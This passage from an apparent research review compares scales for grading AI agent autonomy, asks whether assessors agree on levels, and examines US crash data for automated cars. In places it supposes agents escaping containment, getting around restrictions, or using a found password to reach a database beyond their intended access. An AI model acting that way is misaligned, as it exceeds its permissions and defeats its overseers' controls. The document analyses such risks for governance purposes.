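The levels describe the role a developer intends for the user, but the user may not understand that role. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent. A "collaborator" who doesn't know when to step in may provide little more protection than an observer.

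### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues suggest using the levels in *autonomy certificates*. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would give an independent body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below a particular level. The body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. It could be a government institute, a non-profit organisation or a company.

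The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's specifications or environment, for example by adding a tool that can alter a database. The new tool might not change the agent's autonomy level, so the list of tools attached to the certificate could be more useful than the level for judging the severity of potential harm.

Feng and colleagues themselves give an example in which adjacent levels carry similar risks. In a safety test of whether an agent can earn money by itself, a Level 5 agent passes and a Level 4 agent fails. But the Level 4 agent would succeed if its user clicked "approve" once, so treating it as much safer would be a mistake.

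Researchers have proposed an *assisted evaluation* to check a developer's claim about an agent's autonomy level. Testers first run the agent alone. If its success rate is below a chosen threshold, they repeat the tasks with a user who can give approvals, then with one who also gives advice, and so on. The agent's level depends on the least user involvement it needs to reach the threshold.

Suppose an agent completes 70% of tasks alone and 92% with approvals. It is at Level 4 if the threshold is 90%, and at Level 5 if the threshold is 65%. The evaluation measures how much help the agent needs, which may differ from how much it gets. Even if the 90% threshold put this agent at Level 4, a company could run it unattended, at Level 5, where it would fail 30% of its tasks.

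Liu and colleagues took the autonomy levels in their ARC scheme from this proposal.

### Autonomy as one of four dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give each agent a profile instead of a single level. Their autonomy scale adapts SAE's driving levels, replacing the driver with a "principal", the person or system that directs the agent:

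- **A.0:** the system acts only as the principal dictates.
- **A.1:** it does one automated task, and the principal directly oversees the rest.
- **A.2:** it does a range of tasks, but the principal stays engaged and ready to take control.
- **A.3:** it does most tasks independently, but needs the principal's input for critical decisions.
- **A.4:** it does all tasks independently in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it outside them.
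- **A.5:** it does all tasks without oversight or control.

The second dimension, *efficacy*, is how far an agent can perceive and change its environment. It combines the agent's impact with the kind of environment it works in:

| Environment | Can only observe | Limited impact | Substantial impact | Near-total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated by people | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
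| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

*Goal complexity* runs from GC.0, where an agent has no goal, to GC.5, where it can generate its own goals without limit. The levels in between range from pursuing one goal directly to balancing many subgoals. *Generality* runs from G.0, where an agent has no ability in any domain, through G.1, where it has a single speciality, to G.5, where it can perform every human cognitive task.

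Two of their profiles show why they wanted more than one dimension. AlphaGo is Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an older language model from Anthropic:

| Dimension | AlphaGo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.3: chooses its own moves, but people start and end games | A.3: carries out long sequences of actions without direct supervision |
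| Efficacy | E.1: affects only a simulated game | E.3: acts mainly through people, but can also operate a computer |
| Goal complexity | GC.2: pursues one goal through a complex series of moves | GC.4: coordinates several objectives |
| Generality | G.1: plays one game | G.3: works in several domains |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy level, but the worst AlphaGo can do is lose a game, while Claude could do real damage with someone's computer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore use autonomy to decide how much oversight an agent needs, and efficacy to help determine its level of risk. They consider full autonomy undesirable unless an agent's capabilities are limited and reliably aligned and its effects are contained.

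The efficacy matrix is presented as a rough guide, and it suits software agents poorly. An unsupervised agent that can delete a customer database doesn't clearly fit any row, because the database isn't a simulation, no person has to carry out the deletion, and the agent doesn't handle physical objects. If an engineer must approve the deletion, the environment arguably counts as mediated by people. But then efficacy partly measures supervision, which autonomy is supposed to cover.

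*Nature* published a version of the proposal in August 2026. According to iFeng's *Google DeepMind Team Publishes in Nature* (2026), this version keeps the four dimensions and the example systems but has no working measurements yet. It also leaves open who should draw up the profiles and set the boundaries between levels.

### Control over the program

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, make the most direct claim about risk. The authors, at the AI company Hugging Face, order systems by how much control passes from people to the program. The examples here are for a hypothetical customer-service system:

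| Level | What the AI model controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | The model writes a reply, which the program displays |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | The model sends a complaint to billing or to repairs |
| Tool call | How the program carries out a function | The model chooses the refund tool and fills in the amount |
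| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, and when to continue or stop | The model checks orders and issues refunds until it judges the case closed |
| Fully autonomous agent | What the program can do, by writing and running new code | The model writes and runs its own program for handling refunds |

People have less control at each higher level, but the table doesn't mention human approval. An agent that writes commands and runs each one after an engineer approves it arguably belongs at the top level, since it creates and executes new code. In the text, however, Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints", and the engineer's approval might count as one.

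Taken literally, Mitchell and colleagues' table ranks the two agents from the earlier example in the opposite order to Feng and colleagues' scale. The supervised agent that can delete the database is at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale and the bottom of Feng and colleagues'. The overnight document agent counts as a multi-step agent in the table, one level below the top, but is at or near the top of Feng and colleagues' scale. Mitchell and colleagues' order better matches the damage each agent could do, because permission to run code is itself powerful.

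The four proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | What it grades | Who assigns the level | Claim about risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | How person and AI share a task, alongside capability | Designers and users choose how to work with the AI | Each level brings new kinds of risk |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | The developer, with a possible independent certificate | Autonomy worsens risks, but adjacent levels can be equally risky |
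| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality | Undecided | Efficacy helps determine the level of risk |
| Mitchell and colleagues | How much of the program the model controls | Nobody specified; the level depends on how the program works | Risk rises as people give up control |

### Does risk rise with every level?

Mitchell and colleagues support their claim by considering fourteen values, such as privacy and safety. For five of them, they expect autonomy to bring both benefits and risks:

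- **Assistiveness:** a more autonomous agent can do more for its user, but an employer might use it to replace staff.
- **Efficiency:** an accurate agent saves time, while an inaccurate one creates errors that people must find and fix.
- **Equity:** bias comes largely from the underlying model, whatever the level, and agents could either reduce or increase unfairness at work.
- **Relevance:** an agent with more freedom can find more suitable information, but personalisation can reinforce a user's prejudices.
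- **Sustainability:** running the models uses energy and water, but agents might find new ways to address environmental problems.

For the other nine, they mark risk as rising with autonomy. (An appendix swaps two values, marking equity as rising and humanlikeness as mixed.) Several of these arguments would not survive a like-for-like comparison:

| Value | Why risk would rise | What the argument depends on |
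|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Errors build up over several steps | Autonomy |
| Consistency | Results vary more as the model makes more decisions | Autonomy, though variation may be harmless |
| Flexibility | An agent connected to more systems can do more damage | Permissions |
| Humanlikeness | Users may become dependent or attached | Neither, since even a simple chatbot can seem human |
| Privacy | The agent can combine and share personal data | Mainly permissions, though a supervisor might stop a disclosure |
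| Safety | Harmless actions can combine into a harmful one, with less oversight | Both |
| Security | Attackers can hijack the agent, and new code can cause unforeseen breaches | Mainly permissions, including permission to run new code |
| Trust | People rely on an agent despite its other weaknesses | The other risks |
| Truthfulness | The agent can spread tailored falsehoods on several platforms | Both |

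The argument about accuracy is the most convincing. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of error at each of 50 steps, and the errors are independent. If nobody checks its work, the chance of at least one error is about 39%. If a supervisor catches and corrects nine in ten errors as they happen, the chance that at least one gets through is about 5%. Autonomy therefore makes failure more likely, even with the same tools, but the harm from a failure still depends largely on what the agent is working on.

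Flexibility is the clearest case in which risk depends on a system's permissions. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an agent that could drain a bank account its user had connected for shopping. A tool-call system with access to the account could empty it in one transaction, but a multi-step agent without access couldn't, even though it is a level higher.

The paper describes security risk as jumping at the top level more than rising steadily. At the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent at the top level writes its own code and might get around such a block. The paper's discussion of trust adds little independent support for the claim that risk rises with autonomy, because it explains the risks to trust by referring to seven of the other values.

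### What is reasoned and what is measured

Mitchell and colleagues reached their conclusion by reviewing research, product descriptions, industry surveys and news articles. They did not compare failure rates or losses between levels. They cite tests in which language models gave inconsistent answers, but those tests did not measure the effect of giving the models more control.

They also cite a false alarm from 1980, when computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. This is good evidence that a human check can prevent a disaster, but one case can't show that risk rises at each level. The potential severity of the disaster also depended on the nuclear weapons that commanders might have launched in response.

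The other three proposals rely on reasoning too. Morris and colleagues predicted which risks would accompany each level, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel derived their efficacy scores from definitions, and Feng and colleagues argued from scenarios and earlier research.

Later work sometimes states the link between autonomy and risk more strongly without measuring it. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), on agents that manage computer networks, states that "autonomy raises failure severity", but describes this rule as qualitative and not an empirical measurement. The rule follows from the paper's definition of its levels, which includes permissions. Agents at the bottom can only read information, while those further up can propose changes and then make them. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) likewise argues that the risk of losing oversight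 grows with autonomy, but attributes the problem partly to broader access to tools.

*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) describes an experiment that varied autonomy directly, using three of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels. An agent wrote messages for participants and either needed approval for each one, asked only when a message might violate privacy, or sent everything automatically. The experiment measured participants' privacy concerns and trust, which may not match the harm an agent actually does.

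### The strongest case for the argument

The best reply to these objections is that an agent's permissions may not stay fixed. If developers write every function an agent can use, they can list its possible actions and estimate the worst outcome. Once the agent can write and run new code, nobody can complete that list in advance. The agent might, for instance, find a password in a file and use it to reach a database its developer never meant it to access. The like-for-like test would then understate the effect of autonomy.

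*Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* separates what an agent's design makes possible from what its permissions allow and what it actually does. An agent may be able to rewrite its own configuration but have permission only for routine tasks. The paper argues that permissions and monitoring can't guarantee that a capable agent will stay within those tasks.

Even with fixed permissions, an agent's errors can accumulate before anyone intervenes. In an example iFeng gives from the *Nature* version of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's proposal, an agent controlling a power grid misreads a voltage change. It could reroute power wrongly several times before its supervisor understands the first alert.

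Mitchell and colleagues oppose full autonomy, the top level, because they see many foreseeable harms from it and no clear benefit. Their argument doesn't require risk to rise at every level, because without a clear benefit even a modest increase in risk would be unjustified. Feng and colleagues give two possible exceptions: tasks so complex that a user's involvement would make the result worse, and closed environments where an agent's actions can't affect the outside world.

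The second exception depends on whether the environment is closed. If an agent runs on an isolated machine with no access to passwords or a network, the ability to write code adds little danger unless the agent can escape. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that safety researchers worry that highly capable agents might escape. The case against full autonomy is therefore strongest for agents capable enough to get around their restrictions, and weakest for limited agents in environments that reliably contain them.

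## Would two assessors give the same agent the same level?

An autonomy level can't reliably predict harm unless different assessors would assign the same level. Assessors of AI agents can disagree because the scales measure different things, or because two people interpret the same scale differently.

### Three agents on four scales

Three hypothetical agents differ in their access and supervision. Agent X writes code and holds credentials for a company's live customer database, but asks an engineer to approve each command. Agent Y is the same agent after the engineer has switched off the approval prompts and gone to do other work. Agent Z has read-only access and summarises documents overnight with nobody watching.

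| Scale | X: approves each command | Y: approvals off | Z: read-only, unattended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE-style | 2 | 3 or 4 | 4 |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Partial automation | Full automation | Full automation |
| Feng and colleagues | 1 | 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Fully autonomous agent | Fully autonomous agent | Multi-step agent |

SAE's levels are for driving, so someone has to translate them before they can be applied to other agents. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) suggests treating a return to a stable state as equivalent to a minimal risk condition. On that reading, Y is at Level 4 if it can undo its own half-finished changes when something breaks, and at Level 3 if an engineer has to repair the database. Z can stop at any point, because an unfinished summary leaves nothing to repair. X is closest to Level 2, since a person supervises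 everything it does, but the fit is poor because SAE has no level at which the system waits for approval. SAE didn't need one, since a car can't ask permission before each steering movement.

The ISO/IEC grades assume that Y and Z each finish their whole mission alone.

On the scale from Feng and colleagues, Y and Z are at Level 4 if they contact someone when they get stuck, and at Level 5 if they never do. X is harder to place, and two careful assessors could put it three levels apart. It needs approval for every action, which suggests Level 1, but at Level 1 the user also does the long-term planning, and a coding agent like X usually plans its own work. An assessor who focused on planning might choose Level 4, where the agent plans and the user is called an "approver". Level 1 is the better reading, because a Level 4 agent asks for approval only of selected actions.

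On Mitchell and colleagues' scale, X and Y are both at the top level because they write and run new code. An assessor who counts X's approval prompts as a constraint would place X lower.

Switching off the prompts therefore raises the agent by one or two SAE levels, three ISO/IEC levels, and three or four of Feng and colleagues' levels. Its permissions don't change, so Y can delete the same records as X. The higher levels do reflect a real difference, since nobody is there to catch Y's mistakes. But Y also gets the same level as Z, or nearly the same, on all three scales, although Z can't alter any files. X ranks below Z on these scales but above it in Mitchell and colleagues' table.

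Other scales would give different results. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* grades autonomy as a capability, from deterministic systems up to ones that can modify or replicate themselves, and grades supervision separately. X and Y differ only in supervision, so they must have the same autonomy level on that scale.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* bases its levels partly on how critical an action is. A Level 3 system may take actions of low or moderate criticality without continuous supervision. A Level 4 system may also take highly critical ones, but only within a bounded domain and subject to a rule about reversibility. Z would fit Level 3. Y's actions are too critical for Level 3, and if it can delete data permanently, it presumably breaks the reversibility rule for Level 4. Y would then fit no level, which is a useful warning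 to the company running it.

### Reading autonomy from code

Someone who doubts a developer's description of an agent could look at its source code. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* with applications built on AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents. Their taxonomy scores five attributes as lower, middle or higher. Two concern the agent's impact (actions and environment), and three concern oversight.

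The pilot covered ten applications: five of the most popular projects that depend on AutoGen, and five others chosen for their significance. Three researchers scored each one, mostly by looking for particular settings in the code, and then agreed on a consensus score. The numbers in brackets show how many applications received each score:

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy | Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) |
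|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only (0) | Pre-configured tools (2) | Can run any code (8) | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limits on internet, memory and computing power (1) | Isolated in a container (2) | Access to the internet and the host machine (7) | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Agents interact in a fixed sequence (2) | Flexible, with a limit (5) | No limit (3) | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user (2) | Consults the user about stopping (1) | Never consults the user (7) | 0.65 |
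| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users (5) | Logs (5) | No logs (0) | 0.47 |

Fleiss' kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance. If P is the share of pairs of ratings that match and Pₑ is the share expected to match by chance, kappa is (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ). A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Across all five attributes, kappa was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial.

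Agreement was lowest on actions, the attribute most relevant to how much damage an agent could do. Developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks, so AutoGen's settings don't show everything an application can do.

However, the figure of 0.30 probably makes the raters look less consistent than they were. If their individual scores were distributed like the consensus scores, chance agreement on actions would be 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, and a kappa of 0.30 would mean that about 78% of pairs matched. The same calculation for orchestration gives 38% chance agreement and about 80% total agreement. The raters may have agreed nearly as often on actions as on orchestration, but with eight applications in one category, more of their agreement on actions could be due to chance. Ten applications are also too few for a precise estimate.

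The profiles distinguish some agents that a single level would group together. GPT-Academic can run any code in an unconstrained environment but always consults its user, much like X. AutoTx never consults its user but has only pre-configured tools and runs in a container, so it is a little closer to Z. Cihon and colleagues didn't combine the attributes into one level. To do that, they would have had to decide whether freedom from approval counts for more than freedom of action.

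Some of the scores are hard to reproduce from the published description. Dream Team and GraphRAG each have one sub-agent that involves a person, while the sub-agents that carry out the work run without one. The scoring guide puts mixed settings in the middle category, but the consensus scores put Dream Team at the higher end and GraphRAG at the lower. This may be because the person is the main source of input in one application and a fallback in the other, but that distinction isn't in the guide.

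A rater can also read the code correctly and still misjudge the agent. AutoGen's "always" setting makes an agent ask for human input after every step, but if the developer has also set up an automatic reply, the agent may carry on after a delay. A container protects the machine an agent runs on but not necessarily anything else, because by default the agent can still reach the internet. If X ran in a container, its environment score would fall to the middle category, but with the right credentials it could still delete a database on another machine.

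### Thirty products

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the largest exercise in assigning levels to real agents. It describes, as of the end of 2025, 30 widely used or otherwise significant products selected from 95 candidates. For each product, it has 45 fields of information, including the product's level on Feng and colleagues' scale.

They relied on public documents, demonstrations and what they could see in the products' interfaces. They ran no experiments, and even for open-source agents they read the documentation rather than the code. For platforms on which customers build their own agents, they graded the most capable agent that a customer could readily set up, so the level is an upper limit and customers' actual agents may be well below it.

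Chat assistants were mostly at Levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at Levels 4 and 5. Platforms for building business agents were at Levels 1 and 2 while a customer was designing an agent, but the finished agents often ran at Levels 3 to 5, started by events such as an incoming email. These ranges have exceptions, because many products span several levels:

| Product | Lowest level | Highest level |
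|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 1, when it only plans | 4, with automatic approval |
| Perplexity | 2, in ordinary use | 5, in its Deep Research mode |
| ChatGPT Atlas (OpenAI) | 2 | 4 |
| Agentforce (Salesforce) | 1, during design | 3, once deployed |
| Breeze (HubSpot) | 1, during design | 5, with automatic triggers |

By default, Claude Code asks permission to run commands and edit files, but a user can turn on automatic approval. Its level depends on these settings, so calling it "a Level 4 agent" is not very informative. A buyer would need to know which settings the company's staff use.

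The Index can't be used to compare agents like X with agents like Z because it included only products that had write access to a computer and reached at least Level 2. It excluded read-only agents, however autonomous they were.

Developers also disclosed little that would help someone judge a failure's likely severity. Staufer and colleagues found no public information in 135 of 240 safety-related fields. Only nine of the 30 products had documented sandboxing or other isolation. They found no internal safety test results for 25 products and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Twelve either gave users no way to monitor usage or only notified them when they hit a limit, and four ran autonomously without a documented way to stop them. An assessor working from public documents can't tell whether a safeguard is missing or just undocumented.

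### How often do raters agree?

Staufer and colleagues published no figure for agreement on the autonomy levels. They had a second annotator review every entry and reported discrepancies in 37 of 1,350 fields, or 2.7%. The rate for autonomy levels could be much higher, because most fields hold simpler facts, such as where a company is incorporated, and all 30 autonomy entries could be among the 37 discrepancies. Someone reviewing an existing answer is also more likely to accept it than to arrive at it independently.

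Kevin Feng, one of the Index's authors, is also the lead author of the scale it uses. His involvement probably brought the assigned levels closer to how the scale was meant to be applied, but it also makes the Index weak evidence of how people new to the scale would apply it.

There appears to be no published measure of how often independent assessors agree on a deployed agent's level on any of the four scales in the first table. The nearest evidence comes from studies that rated something else:

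- **Work sessions.** Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals do the same data-analysis task with the same coding agent. Two researchers independently rated how much each person delegated, on a five-level scale. They chose the same level in half of the sessions and adjacent levels in the other half.
- **Tasks.** *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) had 52 AI experts judge how much human involvement various work tasks needed, with at least two experts for each task. Agreement was 0.51 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.
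- **Preferences.** For *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), two researchers classified how much AI autonomy software developers said they would accept, using the answers of 67 developers. Their agreement was 0.94 on a weighted kappa.

The high figure for preferences suggests that people can apply an autonomy scale consistently when they read the same short text. Grading an agent also requires finding out how it works and deciding which of its settings count.

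Ma and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.65, which isn't comparable to the 0.64 for AutoGen applications. The weighting treats a difference of one level as a sixteenth as serious as a difference of four, so raters can get a high kappa even if they choose different levels half the time. That is acceptable for research on general patterns, and these researchers settled their disagreements before analysing the results. It would be less acceptable if a law imposed duties from Level 4 upwards, because whether an agent near that threshold was regulated might depend on who assessed it.

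### Intent, code and use

Much of the disagreement comes from assessors using different evidence. An assessor can look at what the developer intends, what the code permits or what people actually do.

SAE's levels are based on intent, and Feng and colleagues likewise define autonomy by how an agent is "designed to operate". Intent is stable, easy to look up, and available before anyone has used the product. But it doesn't reflect later changes to an agent's settings. If X's developer meant people to use it with the approval prompts on, its intended level remains 1 even after an engineer switches them off and turns it into Y.

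Code shows what the agent can do without a person, including things the developer doesn't advertise. Its main weakness is that much of the relevant information may be elsewhere. The approval setting might be in a user's preferences and the database credentials in a company's password manager, so an inspector could read every line of the program and still be unable to tell X from Y. The code also doesn't show whether the engineer reads commands before approving them. A person who approves everything unread gives X much the same autonomy as Y, and Feng and colleagues name this "rubber stamping" as an unsolved problem for designers of Level 4 agents.

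Observation can reveal this if the observer watches the person as well as the agent's logs, since careful and careless approvals may look identical in a log. Asking people isn't a good substitute. Ma and colleagues found that participants' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed. Observation has the opposite weakness to code inspection, because it covers only what happened. If X spent a month fixing web pages and never touched the database, a record of that month would not show that X could have deleted the database.

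Feng and colleagues propose assisted evaluation, which measures how much help an agent needs to succeed. Treating its result as equivalent to the others would add to the confusion. X and Y would get the same result because they are equally able to do the work alone.

Observed use is the best guide to the autonomy of a particular company's agent, followed by the agent's current settings. Intent is a reasonable basis for labelling a product before sale. An assessor could avoid many disputes by recording the basis and the settings with the level, for example "Level 4 by current settings, approvals off".

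### How much of each scale is about the interface?

Approval prompts and takeover requests are *interface features*: they concern how the user and the system interact, not what the system can reach or change. One way to see how much a scale depends on them is to change the interface and the permissions separately. The table shows what happens when the engineer turns X into Y, and then what happens if an administrator withdraws Y's database credentials but lets it keep writing and running code:

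| Scale | Interface features in the scale | Approvals switched off | Credentials withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE-style | Who supervises, and who takes over after a failure | Level rises | Same level, or higher |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Who controls, stands by or intervenes, at most levels | Level rises | Same level |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role, at every level | Level rises | Same level |
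| Mitchell and colleagues | None in the table of levels | Same level | Same level |
| Cihon and colleagues | Two of the five attributes | One attribute rises | Same scores |

Feng and colleagues deliberately define their levels by interface features alone, because they treat an agent's tools as a separate matter. Over the range where current agents fall, the SAE-style and ISO/IEC scales also use mostly interface features. Their other criteria are the conditions in which a system can work and, at the top of the ISO/IEC table, whether it can change its own goal.

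Mitchell and colleagues' scale depends least on the interface, but it isn't a scale of permissions either. Its top level depends on one powerful permission, running new code, and no level refers to what that code can reach. Cihon and colleagues' taxonomy comes closest to covering both the interface and permissions, with two attributes for impact. But its settings record whether an agent can run code and whether it is in a container, and neither setting changes when someone revokes one of the agent's passwords.

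Y's SAE-style level could rise if the administrator removed its most dangerous permission, access to the database. With that access, Y may need an engineer to repair a half-finished change, which keeps it at Level 3. Without it, Y might only have to discard unfinished code and stop, which would qualify it for Level 4.

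## Do crashes get worse as the driving level rises?

Cars offer the best test of whether autonomy levels track harm. A manufacturer assigns a driving feature's level before anyone buys it, whereas assessors may disagree about an AI agent's level. Serious crashes also leave police reports, insurance claims and federal records, which help estimate both the probability of a crash per mile and its severity.

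### The US crash reports

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has collected reports of crashes involving automation under its Standing General Order. The manufacturers and operators named in the order must report certain crashes on public roads if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. They must therefore report such a crash even if the system handed control back to the driver two seconds before impact.

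NHTSA puts Level 2 in one category and Levels 3 to 5 together in another. The current rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025):

| Result of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
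| A vehicle towed away | No report needed | Report within five days |
| Property damage probably above $1,000 | No report needed | Report the following month |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle crashed alone or struck something | No report needed | Report the following month |

These rules took effect on 16 June 2025. The amendment removed a one-day reporting deadline, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). It also added the damage threshold for Levels 3 to 5, where companies previously had to report any physical contact, so counts from before and after that date cannot be compared. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised the new version for dropping some reports and doing little about crashes that companies fail to report.

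Crash counts for different levels aren't comparable, because a crash that only dents a bumper can appear in the records at Level 4 but not at Level 2. On its web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the regulator NHTSA justifies the stricter reporting criteria by citing the higher level of automation and the absence of drivers. A reader could mistake the extra reports for proof that higher levels are more dangerous.

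Companies also learn about crashes in different ways. A driverless taxi usually records a collision in detail and sends the data to its operator. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and some manufacturers hear about a crash only if the owner contacts them and mentions that the automation was on. The reported level can also be wrong, because companies have sometimes put Level 2 systems in the higher category and vice versa. The higher category also includes prototypes with a safety driver.

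Many of the reported incidents are trivial. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (*Rise of the machines*, 2026) studied the reports on Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers. After removing duplicates and incidents that didn't qualify, such as running over small debris, they had 736 crashes. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 22% of these to the police.

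### How missing mileage can reverse a ranking

NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. Suppose a Level 2 system is on during 400 airbag crashes in a year, while a fleet of Level 4 taxis has 100. The Level 2 system looks four times as dangerous, but the ranking per mile depends on how much people used it:

| System | Airbag crashes | Miles with the system on | Crashes per million miles |
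|---|---|---|---|
| Level 4 taxis | 100 | 100 million | 1 |
| Level 2, if drivers use it a lot | 400 | 2 billion | 0.2 |
| Level 2, if drivers use it little | 400 | 200 million | 2 |

The ranking reverses at 400 million miles. Unless the manufacturer publishes its mileage, an outsider can't tell which system crashes more often.

Real counts can mislead in the same way. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists 537 relevant incidents at Levels 3 to 5 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, and marks the trend in harm as increasing. But Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, drove about 40 million miles without a driver in 2024 and about 120 million in 2025. Incidents nearly doubled while Waymo's mileage tripled, so the rate may well have fallen. These figures can't give a reliable rate, because the incidents include other companies' vehicles and the reporting rules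 changed halfway through 2025.

### Level 2: no clear benefit or harm

IIHS and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), avoid these problems by comparing cars of the same make with and without a Level 2 system. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) describes HLDI's 2021 studies of insurance claims per year of cover. Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property than Rogues without them. Adding Nissan's Level 2 system brought no further reduction. Adding BMW's Level 2 system to the car's other safety and cruise-control features also made no difference.

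HLDI gets its data from insurers of 85% of US private passenger vehicles, according to the trade magazine Work Truck. The data don't include the type of road or whether the system was on, so claims for scrapes in car parks could hide a benefit on freeways.

Cicchino therefore looked at police-reported crashes in 17 states from 2013 to 2022. The study focused on freeways, where drivers mostly use Level 2, and on two kinds of crash it might prevent: hitting the car in front and drifting out of the lane. For exposure, it used mileage that HLDI had estimated from odometer readings. The comparison group was cars that already had the relevant crash-avoidance features, such as emergency braking, but not Level 2:

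| Crash rate with Level 2 | Freeways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan Rogue, hitting the car in front | 26% lower | 43% lower |
| Nissan Rogue, leaving the lane | 25% lower | 31% lower |
| BMW, leaving the lane | 11% lower, not statistically significant | No significant difference |

The freeway figures for the Rogue look like a safety benefit, although they are borderline statistically significant. But the differences are even larger on slow roads, where people seldom use the system and it often can't work, so something else must explain at least part of them. Cicchino suggests that people who pay for the optional system may drive differently. Their cars may also have better headlights, since the difference in lane departures was greatest in the dark.

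Emergency braking had a much clearer effect. Rogues with it had rear-end crashes on freeways at about half the rate of Rogues without it. This was the largest safety improvement in the study, and emergency braking doesn't count towards a car's level.

These results have limits. Cicchino knew which cars had Level 2 but not when drivers turned it on, and use varies greatly. In one study of General Motors cars, drivers never used Super Cruise in 28% of the cars that had it. Both systems were also early designs that Nissan and BMW have since replaced. Above all, Cicchino counted crashes rather than injuries, so the study can't show whether Level 2 crashes are more severe.

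Tesla separates major from minor collisions in its figures for its newer Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), Tesla reports about 5.1 million miles per major collision with the system on, against 0.7 million for a US benchmark. For minor collisions, the figures are 1.5 million and 0.23 million. The comparison is weak because the benchmark is average driving rather than similar cars on similar roads. Even taken at face value, the figures suggest that crashes are rarer with the system on but hardly milder, with about 3.4 minor collisions for every major one, compared with about 3.0 in the benchmark.

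### Level 3: too little data

Nobody can calculate a Level 3 crash rate from NHTSA's reports alone, because the agency groups Level 3 with Levels 4 and 5 and doesn't collect mileage for any of them. Most of the crashes in that category involve driverless taxis and their prototypes, so readers can learn almost nothing from the category's figures about private cars with a Level 3 feature.

Without separate Level 3 data, nobody can check whether inattention is most dangerous at Levels 2 and 3, as SAE's remark about monitoring users implies. A study would also need to account for speed. A Level 3 feature that works only in traffic jams could make frequent mistakes and still have mild crashes, because the traffic is slow.

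### Level 4: fewer injuries per mile

Nearly all the evidence on Level 4 crash rates concerns Waymo, because other operators publish little or no mileage. The main peer-reviewed comparison is by Waymo's own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares 56.7 million driverless miles with police-reported crashes and mileage for human drivers. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, the study found that Waymo had 96% fewer crashes at intersections than human drivers.

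Waymo now publishes figures to June 2026 using similar methods. It weights the human crash rate towards the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death over the distance its taxis drove, compared with about three for Waymo. The data come from crash reports that Waymo must file with NHTSA, and other researchers can download the data to check the calculations.

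Two other comparisons come from outside Waymo, but neither is fully independent of it. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of insurance claims, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises that study. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS did their own analysis of the crash reports but had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures.

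| Study | Driverless miles | Comparison group | Injury result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
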